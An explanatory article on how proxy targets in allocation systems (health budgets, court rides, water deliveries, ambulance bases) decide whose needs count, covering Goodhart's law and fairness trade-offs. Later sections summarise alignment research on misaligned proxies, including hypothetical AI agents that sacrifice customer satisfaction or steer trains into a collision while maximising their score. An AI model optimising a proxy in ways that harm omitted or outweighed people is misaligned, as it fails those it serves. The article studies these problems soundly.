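# Proxy objectives in automated resource allocation: how population, output and throughput targets change whose needs count

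## What an allocation system is told to do, and what equal need means

An allocation system is a formula, an optimisation program or a trained model that determines who gets how much of a scarce resource. Health services use such systems to divide budgets between regions, ambulance services to choose where vehicles wait, and delivery firms to plan routes. Designers give each system an objective, or target, which is a number to maximise or minimise, such as people reached, damage avoided or parcels delivered per hour. Usually that number is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what matters. The choice of proxy affects who receives the resource, and people who are remote, few, poor or missing from the data can lose their share without anyone having decided that they should.

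### An everyday case: rides to court

Missing a mandatory court date can have severe consequences, and some people miss theirs because they have no way to get there. A public defender's office that can afford rides for some clients, but not for all who would benefit, has to choose who gets one. *Learning to be Fair* (2021), a paper on algorithms for such decisions, works through this choice using past court records. Its set-up contains the parts that every allocation system has.

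The resource is a budget for rides, at an assumed price of $5 per mile. The candidates are the clients with court dates in 2019. The data are records from 2017 and 2018, from which the researchers estimated each client's chance of appearing without help, using age, race, the severity of the offence, past appearances, the day and month of the appointment, and the distance to the courthouse. The objective is to increase the number of appearances, and the natural method is to rank clients by estimated gain per dollar and work down the list until the money runs out. The budget is a constraint, and an agency could add others, such as a floor, which guarantees every person or place a minimum before the system optimises anything else. The objective, constraints and data together form the specification, the written description of what the system should do.

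Specifying what an allocation system should do can be harder than running it. Malawi's government wanted a formula for its health budget that would serve efficiency and equity, but both terms first had to be defined in a form the formula could use. According to *Allocating resources to support universal health coverage*, the designers defined efficiency as alignment with a national package of cost-effective services, and equity as an equal opportunity for every area to deliver that package at its standard level. Another committee might have defined equity as equal funding per person or equal life expectancy, and allocated the money differently. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) call this gap between intention and written objective the specification problem, and consider it practically impossible to close completely.

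### Why designers use proxies

Need is hard to measure. To find out how ill each region is, an official would have to examine a large sample of its people and then defend a view of how a bad back compares with depression. Some needs also take years to appear. The harm from a missed screening appointment may surface long after the health service has spent the budget that could have prevented it. The philosopher Sven Neth criticizes proxies in *Against Proxy Optimization*, but grants that people can use them to make decisions when the true values are too complicated to measure.

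Neth distinguishes several ways in which a proxy can differ from the real goal. It may leave out some of the features that matter, as a count of hospital patients leaves out sick people who never reach a hospital. It may include every feature but give them the wrong weights. Or it may measure something else that correlates with the goal, as death rates correlate with illness. In Neth's model, a feature can be one person's well-being, so a proxy that omits that feature doesn't count that person's well-being.

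Population, economic output and throughput (the amount handled per unit of time, such as vehicles per hour) are among the most common proxies, and each has several advantages. A census already counts population. A headcount objective counts each person reached as one, however badly off they are, so nobody counts for more because of wealth or connections. Economic output measures different kinds of loss, such as a flooded factory and a closed road, in one unit, and the wealth a project protects can later pay for other services. Operators can see within minutes whether a change has improved throughput, and each extra parcel or vehicle handled normally means another person served. A planner who gives up these measures has to replace them, and measures of need have problems too.

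### Need, demand, past use and benefit

A person's need is the shortfall in health, safety or access that a service exists to make up. It is easily confused with demand, which is what people ask for. *Sharing resources for health in England* (1976) distinguished the two. It was the report of the Resource Allocation Working Party, a committee that the British government set up in 1975 to change how the National Health Service (NHS) divided money between regions. According to *Resource Allocation for Equity in the British National Health Service, 1948-89* (Gorsky and Millward, 2018), the Working Party held that public demand tended to be "always one jump ahead" of what the country's limited resources could deliver. Demand also depends on knowing what to ask for and having the time to ask, and people in great need often lack both.

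Past use, the amount of service people have actually received, is recorded, but it depends on supply because people can only use what exists near them. Gorsky and Millward report that surveys in Liverpool, Manchester and London around 1970 found that hospital use responded to existing provision rather than to the underlying population. Past spending also reflects existing provision. *The Resource Allocation Working Party* (Gorsky and Preston, 2014), a transcript of recollections by people involved, records an early example from the 1920s, when central government matched what local authorities spent on maternity care and tuberculosis. This tended to reward places that already had services. The government dropped the scheme in 1929.

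The English health service still estimates need from use, because it has no better measure, and then corrects for supply. NHS England's *Technical guide to allocation formulae and convergence for 2026/27 allocations* (2025) explains the method. Statisticians model how much care individuals use, given their age, past diagnoses, neighbourhood and measures of supply such as the distance to a family doctor. When they calculate each area's need, they set the supply measures to the national average, so that an area with few clinics does not appear to need less care merely because its residents could not get an appointment.

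This correction misses people who hardly use care at all. NHS England therefore distributes part of the money according to avoidable mortality, meaning deaths that prevention or timely treatment could have averted. This share is 10.2% for core services, 15% for primary medical care and 5% for specialised services. NHS England's expert advisers have not been able to recommend a share based on evidence, so these percentages are judgements, although the rest of the formula is heavily statistical.

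Expected benefit, by contrast, is the improvement that the resource would bring about. Hugh Bayley, a British member of parliament, proposed that the health service define need as "ability to benefit from treatment", and he counted pain relief and help with living with symptoms as benefits. This definition can reverse the order of a queue, although it is appealing because a patient hardly needs a treatment that does nothing for them. A family that will very probably become homeless again whichever service it receives is in great need, but on Bayley's definition it has little claim to the most intensive help. Whether such a family should come first or last is a moral question, and adopting a definition that merges need with benefit settles it without debate.

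### Three views of a fair share

Even a planner who could measure need and benefit exactly would still have to decide how to divide the resource.

A utilitarian planner aims for the greatest total benefit, with each person counting once. The best argument for this is opportunity cost. Bayley stresses that whatever the service gives one patient it cannot give another, and the patients who go without matter as much as the one being treated. The view is also impartial, because nobody's gain counts for more because of their address or rank. A headcount is the simplest version of this objective, but it measures total benefit accurately only where each person reached gains about the same amount. Economic output is a less direct measure, because a total in money gives more weight to people who own or earn more. The argument that each person counts once therefore does not support an output target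 without further argument.

The Working Party is the clearest official source for a rival view, equal access for equal need. Its general form, the equal-need criterion, is that people with the same need should have the same service, or the same chance of it, wherever they live and whatever they earn. In the 1970s the health service fell well short of this. Gorsky and Millward cite a 1975 finding that regional spending on hospital services ranged from 41% above the national average to 23% below it. The NHS had inherited hospitals from charities and local councils, and for decades money largely went to the places that already had them.

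The Working Party's formula began with each region's population. It then adjusted for age and sex, using national rates of service use, and for illness, using standardised mortality ratios, which compare the deaths in a region with the number that its age and sex profile would predict. Further adjustments covered patients who crossed regional boundaries, the costs of teaching hospitals and the cost of running services in London. The committee chose mortality carefully as a proxy. The Socialist Health Association's *Information And the Resource Allocation Working Party* (2013) lists the points on which researchers advised it, including whether an indicator was reliable, independent of existing facilities and correlated with the need for care. Ministers phased the formula in slowly. The regions' budgets spanned a range of 22% around their targets in 1979/80, and about 11% by 1988/89.

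*Achieving equity in health service commissioning* gives two reasons for aiming at equal access rather than equal use or equal health. Equalising use or outcomes would require the state to interfere heavily in how people choose to live, and the causes of ill health lie largely outside health care, whereas access is something a health service can provide. NHS England still puts equal opportunity of access for equal need at the centre of its allocations. This principle is less helpful when needs are unequal, because a rule for treating like cases alike does not settle how much more the sicker of two patients should get.

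The utilitarian planner and the Working Party differ most over cost. Serving a scattered population costs more per person, so NHS England gives extra money for ambulance services in sparsely populated areas and for unavoidably small hospitals in remote ones. The *Wales NHS Resource Allocation Review* follows the same principle in its basic rule, which sets an area's funding at its health needs multiplied by the cost of meeting them. A utilitarian planner, who wants the greatest total benefit from a fixed budget, has to treat the same high cost as a reason to spend the money elsewhere.

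The remaining view gives priority to the worst off. Its best-known argument comes from the philosopher John Rawls, and *Conflicting demands on a modern healthcare service* applies it to the NHS. Rawls asked what principles people would accept if they did not know their wealth, natural endowments or place in society. He argued that they would permit inequalities only if these most benefit the least advantaged, because any of them might turn out to be in that group. In allocation, the corresponding rule is maximin, which makes the worst-served person or group as well served as possible.

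Critics reply that under maximin, large sums can go to tiny improvements for someone the service can barely help. How often that happens is partly an empirical question. In *Scarce Societal Resource Allocation and the Price of (Local) Justice*, Nguyen, Das and Garnett tested maximin on data for 13,940 households and four homelessness services with limited capacity. They used estimates of how likely each household was to need help again after each service, and assigned households to services under different rules. The rule with the lowest total gave 3,682 expected returns. A strict form of maximin, which helps the worst-placed household first, then the next worst, and so on, gave 3,774. The price of fairness, the share of the total that a planner gives up to follow a fairness rule, was about 2.5%. Maximin also lowered the highest risk that any household faced from 93.0% to 89.7%.

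Nguyen and colleagues also tried a rule that ranks households by how much they stand to lose from a poorer service, which is close to Bayley's idea of need as ability to benefit. It made the total only 0.3% worse, but it left the highest risk at 93.0%. So the choice between need and benefit mattered to the worst-placed household even in a setting where fairness had little effect on the total. In some settings the loss in the total will be larger. In theory, the loss from strict maximin can grow with the number of people, and in simulations it rose most where some people were very easy to help and others very hard.

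Philosophers have not found a principle that settles such trade-offs. *If You're a Rawlsian, How Come You're So Close to Utilitarianism* reports that Norman Daniels, who extended Rawls's theory to health, lists how much priority to give the sickest over a larger total benefit as one of the unresolved conflicts. Daniels holds that no theory of opportunity is fine-grained enough to answer this question.

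### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

Whichever view a planner adopts, the system works from measurements, and a measure tends to stop tracking what it measured once someone makes it a target. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse" when someone uses it to control events. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms behind the collapse, which often occur together.

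Regressional Goodhart occurs because a score is the true value plus some noise, so selecting the highest scores also selects for noise. If a health fund gives extra money to the ten districts with the highest death rate in a single year, some of those districts will have a lot of illness. Others, especially small ones where a few deaths move the rate, will merely have had a bad year, and they will displace districts with greater lasting need. Averaging over several years and discounting extreme scores both help, which is why *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this mechanism seemingly the easiest to beat. But the effect depends on the kind of error. In a simple model, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a weak effect when errors are normally distributed, but when extreme errors are common enough, the very highest scores go with lower true value.

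Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a system into conditions where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. A similar but milder problem arose with the English formula. Two "digital first" family doctor practices grew rapidly, and their patients were scattered over many districts and differed in age profile from those of surrounding practices. Weights estimated on conventional practices might therefore not fit them. NHS England found that the birth rate among patients of one practice was 0.70 times that of other patients in the same districts, and among patients of the other only 0.35 times, and it adjusted the weights. The formula had not itself driven patients to these practices, so the case shows how a relationship can fail outside its original range better than it shows the effect of selection pressure.

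In causal Goodhart, the planner's own action breaks the link between a proxy and what it stands for. The Working Party replaced a formula, named after the minister Richard Crossman, that based half of a region's allocation on population, a quarter on its existing hospital beds and a quarter on its hospital activity. Beds and activity were meant to indicate need. But a generous allocation paid for more beds, which attracted more patients, and this raised the figures used to set the next allocation. Well-supplied regions could therefore keep appearing needy even if their residents were no more ill.

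Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with its own aims. In England the allocation starts from the number of patients on doctors' lists, which can include people who have moved away. If funding depends on the number of names, a practice has little reason to delete them. NHS England's statisticians tested a variable for the gap between registered and resident populations, to allow for possible "list inflation". Neglect can produce the same gap, so the mechanism is adversarial only where someone keeps the names on the list to get the money.

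### When the measurement is exact

All four mechanisms involve a proxy that drifts away from the goal, which better data, longer averages or an audit can often correct. Unequal service can also arise without drift, error or cheating. In the example of rides to court, suppose the office knows every distance and probability exactly, clients report everything truthfully, and a ride raises each client's chance of appearing by 20 percentage points. At $5 per mile, counting only the outward trip, a ride costs $10 for a client who lives two miles away and $100 for one who lives twenty miles away. With $100, the office can drive ten near clients and expect two more appearances, or drive one distant client and expect 0.2 more. A system that ranks clients by gain per dollar will therefore always fund the near ones first. *Learning to be Fair* points out this tilt towards people who live close to the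 courthouse. A ride helps the distant client just as much, and that client may find it harder to get to court without one.

Where ethnic groups live in different neighbourhoods, an allocation that favours some clients because of distance can also favour one group over another. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) examines the same kind of programme with a budget of $10,000 and calculates the largest number of extra appearances for each way of dividing ride vouchers between groups. Giving vouchers to equal proportions of Black and white clients results in fewer appearances overall. More accurate predictions would not remove this conflict, because the agency wants both equal proportions and as many appearances as possible.

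A utilitarian can defend favoring nearby clients because it gets more people to court, and each extra appearance may keep someone out of jail. Someone who believes in equal access will say that where clients live shouldn't affect their claim to a ride, and will want a different objective or a guaranteed minimum level of service, even if that lowers the total number of appearances. An audit of the data can't settle this disagreement, but it can show whether errors in the data are the problem. If the same people would still go without rides after the office corrected every figure, the cause lies in the objective or the constraints.

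## How a target sets each person's weight

The public defender's office drove nearby clients to court first because it ranked people by gain per dollar. Many allocation systems contain a version of this ranking. Anyone with the figures can use its general form to calculate how much a person's need counts and how much worse off that person would have to be to move up the queue.

### The general form

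Suppose a system gives person i an amount xᵢ of a service, from nothing (0) to a full share (1). The person gets a benefit bᵢ(xᵢ), the target gives that benefit a weight wᵢ, and a full share costs cᵢ. With a budget of B, the task is to

maximise Σ wᵢ·bᵢ(xᵢ), subject to Σ cᵢ·xᵢ ≤ B.

In the simplest case, benefits are linear, so half a share brings half the benefit and bᵢ(xᵢ) = bᵢ·xᵢ. Each unit of budget spent on person i then adds wᵢ·bᵢ/cᵢ to the total. Moving money from someone with a lower ratio to someone with a higher ratio who lacks a full share raises the total, so the best plan funds people in descending order of this ratio until the budget runs out. Doubling a person's cost moves them down the order exactly as far as halving their weight.

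In *The Optimal Allocation of Resources Among Heterogeneous Individuals*, Wang (2020) derives a queue of this kind for a wider class of planners, including those who dislike inequality and those who favour some recipients over others. The result requires that each extra unit benefits a person no more than the last, and that one person's allocation does not affect anyone else. For a planner who adds up benefits, the order depends on how much the next unit would help. As the planner's dislike of inequality grows, the order depends more on how badly off people would be without help. The size of the budget sets the cut-off but never changes the order, so more money does not help people at the back until everyone ahead of them has had their turn.

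### Ten truck-hours of water

A relief agency has ten truck-hours a day for delivering water to a city of 5,000 people and to hill villages with 1,000. Everyone's need is the same. One truckload supplies 500 people, and a delivery takes one hour to the city and four hours to the hills. Supplying everyone would take 18 hours. (The figures below allow part loads, which makes sense if the agency repeats the plan every day and averages over time.)

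If the agency's objective is the number of people served, an hour of driving adds 500 in the city and 125 in the hills. All ten hours therefore go to the city, where 5,000 people get water, and the hills get none. If the agency had started with five hours of driving and doubled its fleet, the hills would still have nothing. They would get their first delivery only once the agency had an eleventh hour of driving.

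The headcount gives everyone the same weight. A hill resident who gets water adds one to the total, just as a city resident does, so this agency does not value people in the hills less. Its plan departs from the equal-need criterion only because of cost.

A serious argument for the plan is that someone who didn't know which of the 6,000 people they were would have an 83% chance of getting water under the headcount, compared with 56% if the agency gave both places the same share. A hill resident can answer that nobody is assigned a place by lottery, and that the same 1,000 people go without water every day.

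### Four ways to lose a place in the queue

People in the hills are at a disadvantage here because each of them costs a lot to serve. The same disadvantage affects anyone who is remote, scattered or slow to serve, even when the target gives them full weight.

A low value per person has the same effect. Suppose the agency replaces its headcount with a target that weights each person by the severity of their need. A hill resident then comes before a city resident only if the hill resident's need is more than four times as great, because delivery to the hills costs four times as much. If the target also weights people by economic output, and output per head is three times as high in the city, the hill resident's need must be more than twelve times as great. Under a plain headcount, a person close to dying of thirst and a person whose tank is half full each count as one, so the agency serves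 the hills last however severe the need there becomes.

People can also be missing from the data. Suppose the agency drops the headcount target and aims to supply the same share of people in both places, but its register lists only 500 of the 1,000 hill residents. It estimates that supplying everyone would take 14 hours, so it plans to cover 71% of each place. The city gets water for 71% of its residents, but the hills get water for only 357 people, or 36%. A hill resident has half a city resident's chance of getting water, even though the rule was equal and the drivers followed it.

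The last way a target can set each person's weight is by counting something other than people, such as households, parcels, vehicles or buildings. If the agency counts households, and the average household has three people in the city and six in the hills, each hill resident has half the weight of a city resident. With severity included, hill residents must have eight times the need of city residents to go first, instead of four times.

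### Equal shares, floors and the rules between them

The agency could instead serve the same share of people in both places. Serving everyone would take 18 hours and the agency has 10, so it can serve 55.6% of each place, or 3,333 people in total, 33% fewer than under the headcount. In this example equal shares are also the maximin solution, since raising one place above 55.6% would pull the other below it. The result depends heavily on how long the hardest deliveries take. If a hill load took 40 hours, equal shares would serve only 11% of each place, or 667 people.

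A floor is more limited. Supplying one hill resident takes as much truck time as supplying four city residents, so guaranteeing water to 25% of the hill residents provides it to 250 people there and takes it from 1,000 in the city, leaving 4,250 people with water in total. Maximin sets the highest floor the budget allows for both places at once, which is 55.6%.

A floor can also reliably produce a result between two extremes, which no weight does when benefits are linear. The hills get nothing while the weight on a hill resident is below four. Once it passes four, they go first and take eight of the ten hours, leaving the city with water for 20% of its people. The agency can also state a floor in public as a promise, as some flood-defence rules do with a limit on the risk that any resident may face. Someone still has to choose the level of the floor, which is 25% here.

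Another way to get intermediate results is to make benefits diminish, so that the first litre counts for more than the last. The best-known family of such objectives is called α-fairness. If uᵢ is what person i ends up with (here, their share of a full ration), the planner maximises

Σ uᵢ^(1−α) / (1−α) for α ≥ 0 other than 1, and Σ log(uᵢ) for α = 1.

At α = 0 this is the plain total, and as α goes to infinity it approaches maximin. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) explains α as a rate of exchange. If person j is better off than person i, a one-unit gain for i makes up for a loss to j of (uⱼ/uᵢ)^α units. In the water example, giving the hills one unit takes four units from the city, so the best plan makes (city share / hill share)^α equal to 4. The city's share is then four times the hills' share at α = 1 and twice the hills' share at α = 2.

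| Rule | City share | Hill share | People reached | Fewer than headcount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount (α = 0) | 100% | 0% | 5,000 | – |
| α = 1 | 83.3% | 20.8% | 4,375 | 12.5% |
| 25% floor for the hills | 80% | 25% | 4,250 | 15% |
| α = 2 | 71.4% | 35.7% | 3,929 | 21.4% |
| Equal shares (maximin) | 55.6% | 55.6% | 3,333 | 33.3% |

Proportional fairness, the case of α = 1, gives every resident the same truck time, six seconds a day, so residents farther away receive less water. Maximin instead gives everyone the same amount of water, which takes more truck time for those farther away. The dispute in health budgeting over whether to equalize funding or service per person is therefore also a dispute about α. Under proportional fairness, longer delivery times to the hills do not reduce the city's supply. If a hill load took 40 hours, the city would keep its 83%, and the hills would drop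 to 2%.

α is hard to choose on principle. Engineers often use proportional fairness to divide bandwidth and time traffic signals, and theorists have derived it from axioms about bargaining, but *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* says the right value for a given application isn't obvious. In *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012) suggest setting α once, as a long-term policy. Their case is air traffic, where bad weather forces authorities to reassign landing slots, and airlines with competing interests are unlikely to accept a balance that changes with each day's data.

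### How much a fairness rule can cost

Bertsimas and colleagues also worked out how high the price of fairness can go. Their result covers any problem in which n parties could each reach the same maximum if the planner favoured them alone, and in which mixtures of feasible outcomes are also feasible. For an α-fair rule with α above 0, the price of fairness is at most

1 − min [x^(1+1/α) + n − x] / [x^(1+1/α) + (n − x)·x],

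where the minimum is over all x between 1 and n. As n grows, the part of the total that is certain to survive shrinks in proportion to n^(−α/(α+1)). For proportional fairness the formula reduces to 1 − (2√n − 1)/n, and for maximin to 1 − 4n/(n+1)².

These bounds are worst cases, and the losses in the water example are well below them. If the example is treated as six districts of 1,000 people, five in the city and one in the hills, the bounds are 35% for α = 1, 42% for α = 2 and 51% for maximin, against actual losses of 12.5%, 21% and 33%. If each of the 6,000 residents counts as a separate party, the maximin bound rises to 99.9%, although the trucks, the water and the actual loss stay the same. The agency can't use the bound to estimate the loss from a fair rule, because the bound depends so much on how the parties are counted. The homelessness data described earlier, with thousands of households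 and a loss of 2.5%, support the same conclusion.

The bounds do help identify situations where the loss can be large. Bertsimas and colleagues constructed examples that came within 0.005 of the bound on average, and within 0.023 in every case. The examples have two groups, one of which needs more of the resource for each unit of benefit, as in the water problem. The loss is large when the group that needs more is also large. If the city and the hills each have 3,000 people, hill deliveries take three times as long, and there is just enough truck time to supply the city, equal shares would reach 1,500 people instead of 3,000.

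Cao, Ding and Granot (2023) sharpen these results in *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness*, which gives exact bounds for proportional fairness with any number of parties, even when their maximum benefits differ. *Tight bounds for the price of fairness* (2025), a newer version of that paper, discusses when the bounds that Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis published in 2011 are already exact. When maximum benefits are equal, the maximin bound is exact for any number of parties, and the proportional fairness bound is exact when the number of parties is a perfect square.

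Greater efficiency can also reduce the lowest party's share. Bertsimas and colleagues compare that share with the lowest share under maximin, and find that in the worst case the fraction that remains shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/α). In the water example, moving from maximin to α = 1 reaches 31% more people but cuts the hills' share by 62.5%.

Wang measures such gaps as the percentage of the resource a planner could save and still do as well by the planner's own standard. A planner who counts heads could reach the 3,333 people served by the equal-shares plan in 6.7 hours, so by that standard the equal-shares plan wastes a third of the truck time. For a planner who looks only at the worse-served place, the headcount plan does no better than leaving the trucks parked, so it wastes all ten hours. The measure therefore ranks the two plans in opposite orders depending on the standard used.

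### Implied weights as an audit

An outsider usually can't see the weights inside a target, and the people who run the system may never have thought about them, but the allocation gives some evidence of what they are. Wang points out that an observer can use the optimal rule in reverse to find the preferences that best fit the planner's choices. The implied weight is the weight that a planner judging by need would have to give each person to choose the same allocation.

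With linear benefits the calculation is short. If a system supplies city residents and passes over hill residents, then the ratio w·b/c must be at least as high for the city. Rearranged, this means that

hill weight / city weight ≤ (city benefit / hill benefit) × (hill cost / city cost).

The auditor has to measure benefit independently of the target, for instance with a survey of how much water each household has. If need is equal in the hills and the city, the right-hand side is 1 × 4. A planner who counts everyone the same could have chosen the headcount plan, so the auditor finds no bias in the weights. If need in the hills is six times as great, the right-hand side falls to 4/6, and a planner who knew this and still chose the same plan would have to count a hill resident as at most two-thirds of a city resident. A planner following the output-weighted target would keep passing over the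 hills until need there was twelve times as great, which corresponds to a weight of one-third.

The auditor should also examine why some people take more time or resources to serve. A delivery to the hills may take four hours because nobody built a depot or a decent road there, in which case the delivery time reflects earlier allocations. Treating that time as a fact of nature would use the results of past plans to excuse the present one.

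When both places get part of what they need, the linear formula is too crude because it gives an implied weight of four for every split. An auditor who assumes diminishing benefits can instead calculate the hill resident's implied weight as 4 × (hill share / city share)^α, where a higher α means benefits diminish faster. The plan with a 25% floor then implies a weight of 1.25 if α is 1, a slight preference for the hills, but 0.39 if α is 2, a heavy discount. A single allocation can't show whether a planner cares little about inequality or little about the hills, so auditors should report the weight for several values of α and treat as firm only the conclusions that hold for all of them.

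Implied weights also don't show how a plan came about. The α = 2 plan is a deliberate compromise, but it delivers exactly the same water (71.4% to the city and 35.7% to the hills) as the equal-shares plan with half the hill residents missing from the register through clerical error. Only checking the register would distinguish the two.

### When the target leaves people out

The missing hill residents are one example of a general problem. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) study what happens when a system keeps raising its score on a target that omits part of what matters. Their model is about AI systems but fits any optimiser, and each of its attributes can represent the welfare of one person or one district.

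Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a state of the world as a list of attributes, each with a lowest possible level. The true value of a state rises with every attribute. A constraint function represents limited resources. It also rises with every attribute, and it must stay at or below zero. The system receives a proxy that rises with some of the attributes and doesn't depend on the others. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its lowest level there.

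The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the system has settled, but an omitted attribute is still above its minimum. Lowering it slightly frees some resources, because C rises with every attribute, and leaves the proxy unchanged, because the proxy doesn't depend on it. Spending those resources on an attribute that the proxy includes gives a feasible state with a higher score, so the system had not reached its best state. In the water example, if the hills are not on the agency's map, moving any truck-hour from there to the city would raise the score.

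The theorem assumes that the proxy always rises with more of an included attribute, but real targets often level off. Once everyone in the city has water, more deliveries there don't raise the score under a sensible target, so a truck no longer needed there might go to the hills. The people in the hills, whom the target omits, then depend on whatever capacity is left over.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell simulate a content recommendation system that optimises only two of the four things its designers care about: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Whichever pair they choose, true value rises at first, then levels off and falls. Having an omitted attribute at its minimum is not always a disaster, but a second theorem gives a condition under which losses have no limit. Take all the states that satisfy the resource constraint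 and have a true value of at least u. If this set is compact for every u, and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, then optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true value below any given level. Compact means, roughly, that moving far enough in any direction leads out of the set, either because the resources run out or because the state has become too bad.

They also give a more practical condition based on an attribute's "sensitivity", which is its effect on true value divided by its effect on the constraint. This is the marginal version of w·b/c. Given some technical assumptions, it is enough for every attribute's sensitivity to fall towards zero as the attribute grows. An extra litre for someone who already has plenty is then worth almost nothing, while the resources used to supply it would still do a great deal of good elsewhere.

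Two remedies follow from the model. The system can improve some attributes while keeping the omitted ones at a floor set at their present levels. Or people can keep revising the proxy. If the proxy covers the most and the least sensitive attributes at each step, and the rest stay fixed, the process converges on the best state, at least when true value and the constraint meet the usual curvature conditions. Neth objects that this requires measuring every attribute and its sensitivity, when people used a proxy because these were hard to measure.

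### Neth's conditions

Neth accepts the first theorem and criticises the second on two grounds. He argues that its conclusion is too weak, because it describes what would happen if an omitted attribute could fall very low, and often the attribute can't. His example has two features, x and y, with true value x + y and the resource constraint 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and neither feature can go below zero. A system that maximises x alone ends at about x = 4.25 and y = 0. For someone who started with 3 of each, true value falls from 6 to 4.25. Someone who started with 2 of each gains slightly. Compactness holds in both cases, and the second person gains only because y can't go below zero.

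Compactness is also too strong a condition, because it fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. If true value can't fall below some level, then at that level the set includes every state within the resource constraint and is unbounded. But a proxy can still do harm when harm has a limit. People in the hills can't have less than no water, but a proxy that leaves them with none still harms them.

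Neth therefore proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* holds if every feasible state with the highest true value leaves at least one omitted feature above its minimum. By the first theorem, optimising the proxy drives every omitted feature to its minimum, so it can't reach the best state. *Actual Balance*, which is stricter, holds if some omitted feature is now above its minimum and every feasible state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the current state. Optimising the proxy then eventually leaves things worse than doing nothing. Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states from better to worse, and Minimal Balance requires even less, since it depends only on which states are best.

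In the water example, these conditions show how much the harm of an omission depends on what one values. Suppose the agency leaves the hills off its map and ends up supplying only the city. For someone who values only the number of people supplied, Minimal Balance fails and the best plan gives the hills nothing anyway, so the omission does no harm.

A planner with a mild dislike of inequality might add up the square roots of everyone's share (equivalent to α = ½). The best plan then scores 5,123 and gives the hills about 6% of what they need, so Minimal Balance holds. The city-only plan scores 5,000, so the omission does some harm. But if the agency was previously running the plan with the 25% floor, which scores 4,972, the omission counts as an improvement, and Actual Balance fails. For a planner who judges plans by the lowest share, moving from the floor to the city-only plan is a loss,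 because that share falls from 25% to zero.

Neth distinguishes ideal proxy loss, measured against the best feasible state, from actual proxy loss, measured against the status quo. A planner should compare the ideal loss with the cost of better measurement. Surveying the hills is worth doing if it costs less than the value lost by leaving them out.

He also offers an argument for Minimal Balance that suits allocation well. It treats the features as people bargaining over a fixed stock, and the proxy as the deal that some of them would make without the others. Minimal Balance then means that a good bargain gives something to at least one of the absent parties. The headcount plan shows that a utilitarian can reject this when serving the absent parties takes a lot of resources.

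All these results describe where optimisation ends, not how quickly things get worse. Neth suggests optimising until true value starts to fall, then stopping to look for a better proxy. He admits it is often hard to know when this has happened. It is harder still when the proxy omits some people, because an agency that watches only the households on its register will see steady improvement while unregistered households lose their supply.

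### When the target includes everyone

A target that covers everybody can still be unsafe. The headcount includes every hill resident, but pursuing it leaves them all without water. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove a general result about such targets in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They define a tradeoff proxy as one that, like true value, rises with every attribute that matters, but may exchange one attribute for another at different rates than true value does.

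The Pareto frontier is the set of feasible states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. Their Theorem 6.1 applies when the feasible set is bounded. For any level η below the best achievable value, some tradeoff proxy drives true value down to η or lower if and only if the frontier contains a point whose true value is η or lower. So for every point on the frontier, including the worst one, there is a target that rewards every attribute and still has its feasible maximum there. The proof constructs this target from a surface that passes through the point and touches the feasible set nowhere else. Such a surface exists because no feasible state is better than a frontier point in one attribute and at least as good in all the others. The target has this surface as a contour and its feasible maximum at the point.

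Their example is a restaurant run by an AI agent that values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and has accurate data on each. The agent can serve more meals by using cheaper ingredients. A target that rises with both meals and satisfaction can still lead it to give up satisfaction completely.

In the water example, the frontier consists of the plans that use all ten hours without giving anyone more than a full share. At one end, the city has full supply and the hills have nothing. At the other, the hills have full supply and the city has 20%, which makes 2,000 people in all. The hill end is the worst point on the frontier for someone who judges by headcount, yet a target that gives hill residents more than four times the weight of city residents leads to it. A headcount target leads to the city end, which someone who judges mainly by the worse-served place regards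 as the worst point. Both targets give weight to every person's water, and the proxy always leads to a plan on the frontier, so no truck sits idle.

True value can even fall to the lowest level in the feasible set, but only if the set contains a state, possibly on its edge, that is not better in every respect than any other state, nor worse in every respect, such as a corner of a tilted rhombus. Cross and colleagues consider such sets possible but not very natural. The water example has no such state, because compared with any other plan, leaving all the trucks parked is worse for somebody and better for nobody.

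A proxy can also fail when it matches human values in most cases. In another of their models, a railway agent controls two switches that can send two trains along four combinations of track. Its values match those of the humans for three combinations, but it gives the highest score to the fourth, in which the trains collide. With continuous states, such a proxy exists however small the region of disagreement is.

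Cross and colleagues emphasise that they prove bad proxies exist, but not how likely they are. They describe the proxy they constructed for the continuous case as not particularly natural, and expect that the more natural proxies under a strict test would be well aligned. To calculate the chance of a bad one, they would need to know how often a training process produces each possible proxy, which their model doesn't include. The headcount is easier to assess because an agency that adopts it knows what the target is. From the costs of the two routes and the size of the fleet, the agency can work out before sending any trucks that the hills will get nothing.

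## Ambulance bases placed to reach the most people

Ambulance planners, like the relief agency, can work out in advance who will not be reached in time, using only a map, a driving speed and a time limit. *Introducing fairness in Norwegian air ambulance base location planning* (Jagtenberg, Vollebergh and colleagues, 2021) cites a review of 17 methods for siting ambulances. All of them optimised for efficiency, which in this field usually means reaching as many people as possible in time.

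### The maximal covering model

Richard Church and Charles ReVelle published the best-known of these methods, the maximal covering location problem, in 1974. An earlier model calculated the smallest number of ambulances needed to cover everyone. Church and ReVelle's method is for services that have too few ambulances to do that, as Chanta (2011) explains in *Improving Quality of Service in EMS Systems by Reducing Disparities*.

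The planner divides the region into small areas, and area i contains aᵢ people (or, in some versions, aᵢ emergency calls a year). There is a list of possible sites, a time limit, and enough money for p bases. Let xⱼ be 1 if the planner opens a base at site j and 0 if not, and let yᵢ be 1 if the plan covers area i and 0 if not. The task is to

maximise Σ aᵢ·yᵢ, subject to Σ xⱼ = p and, for every area i, yᵢ ≤ Σ xⱼ over the sites j that can reach i within the limit.

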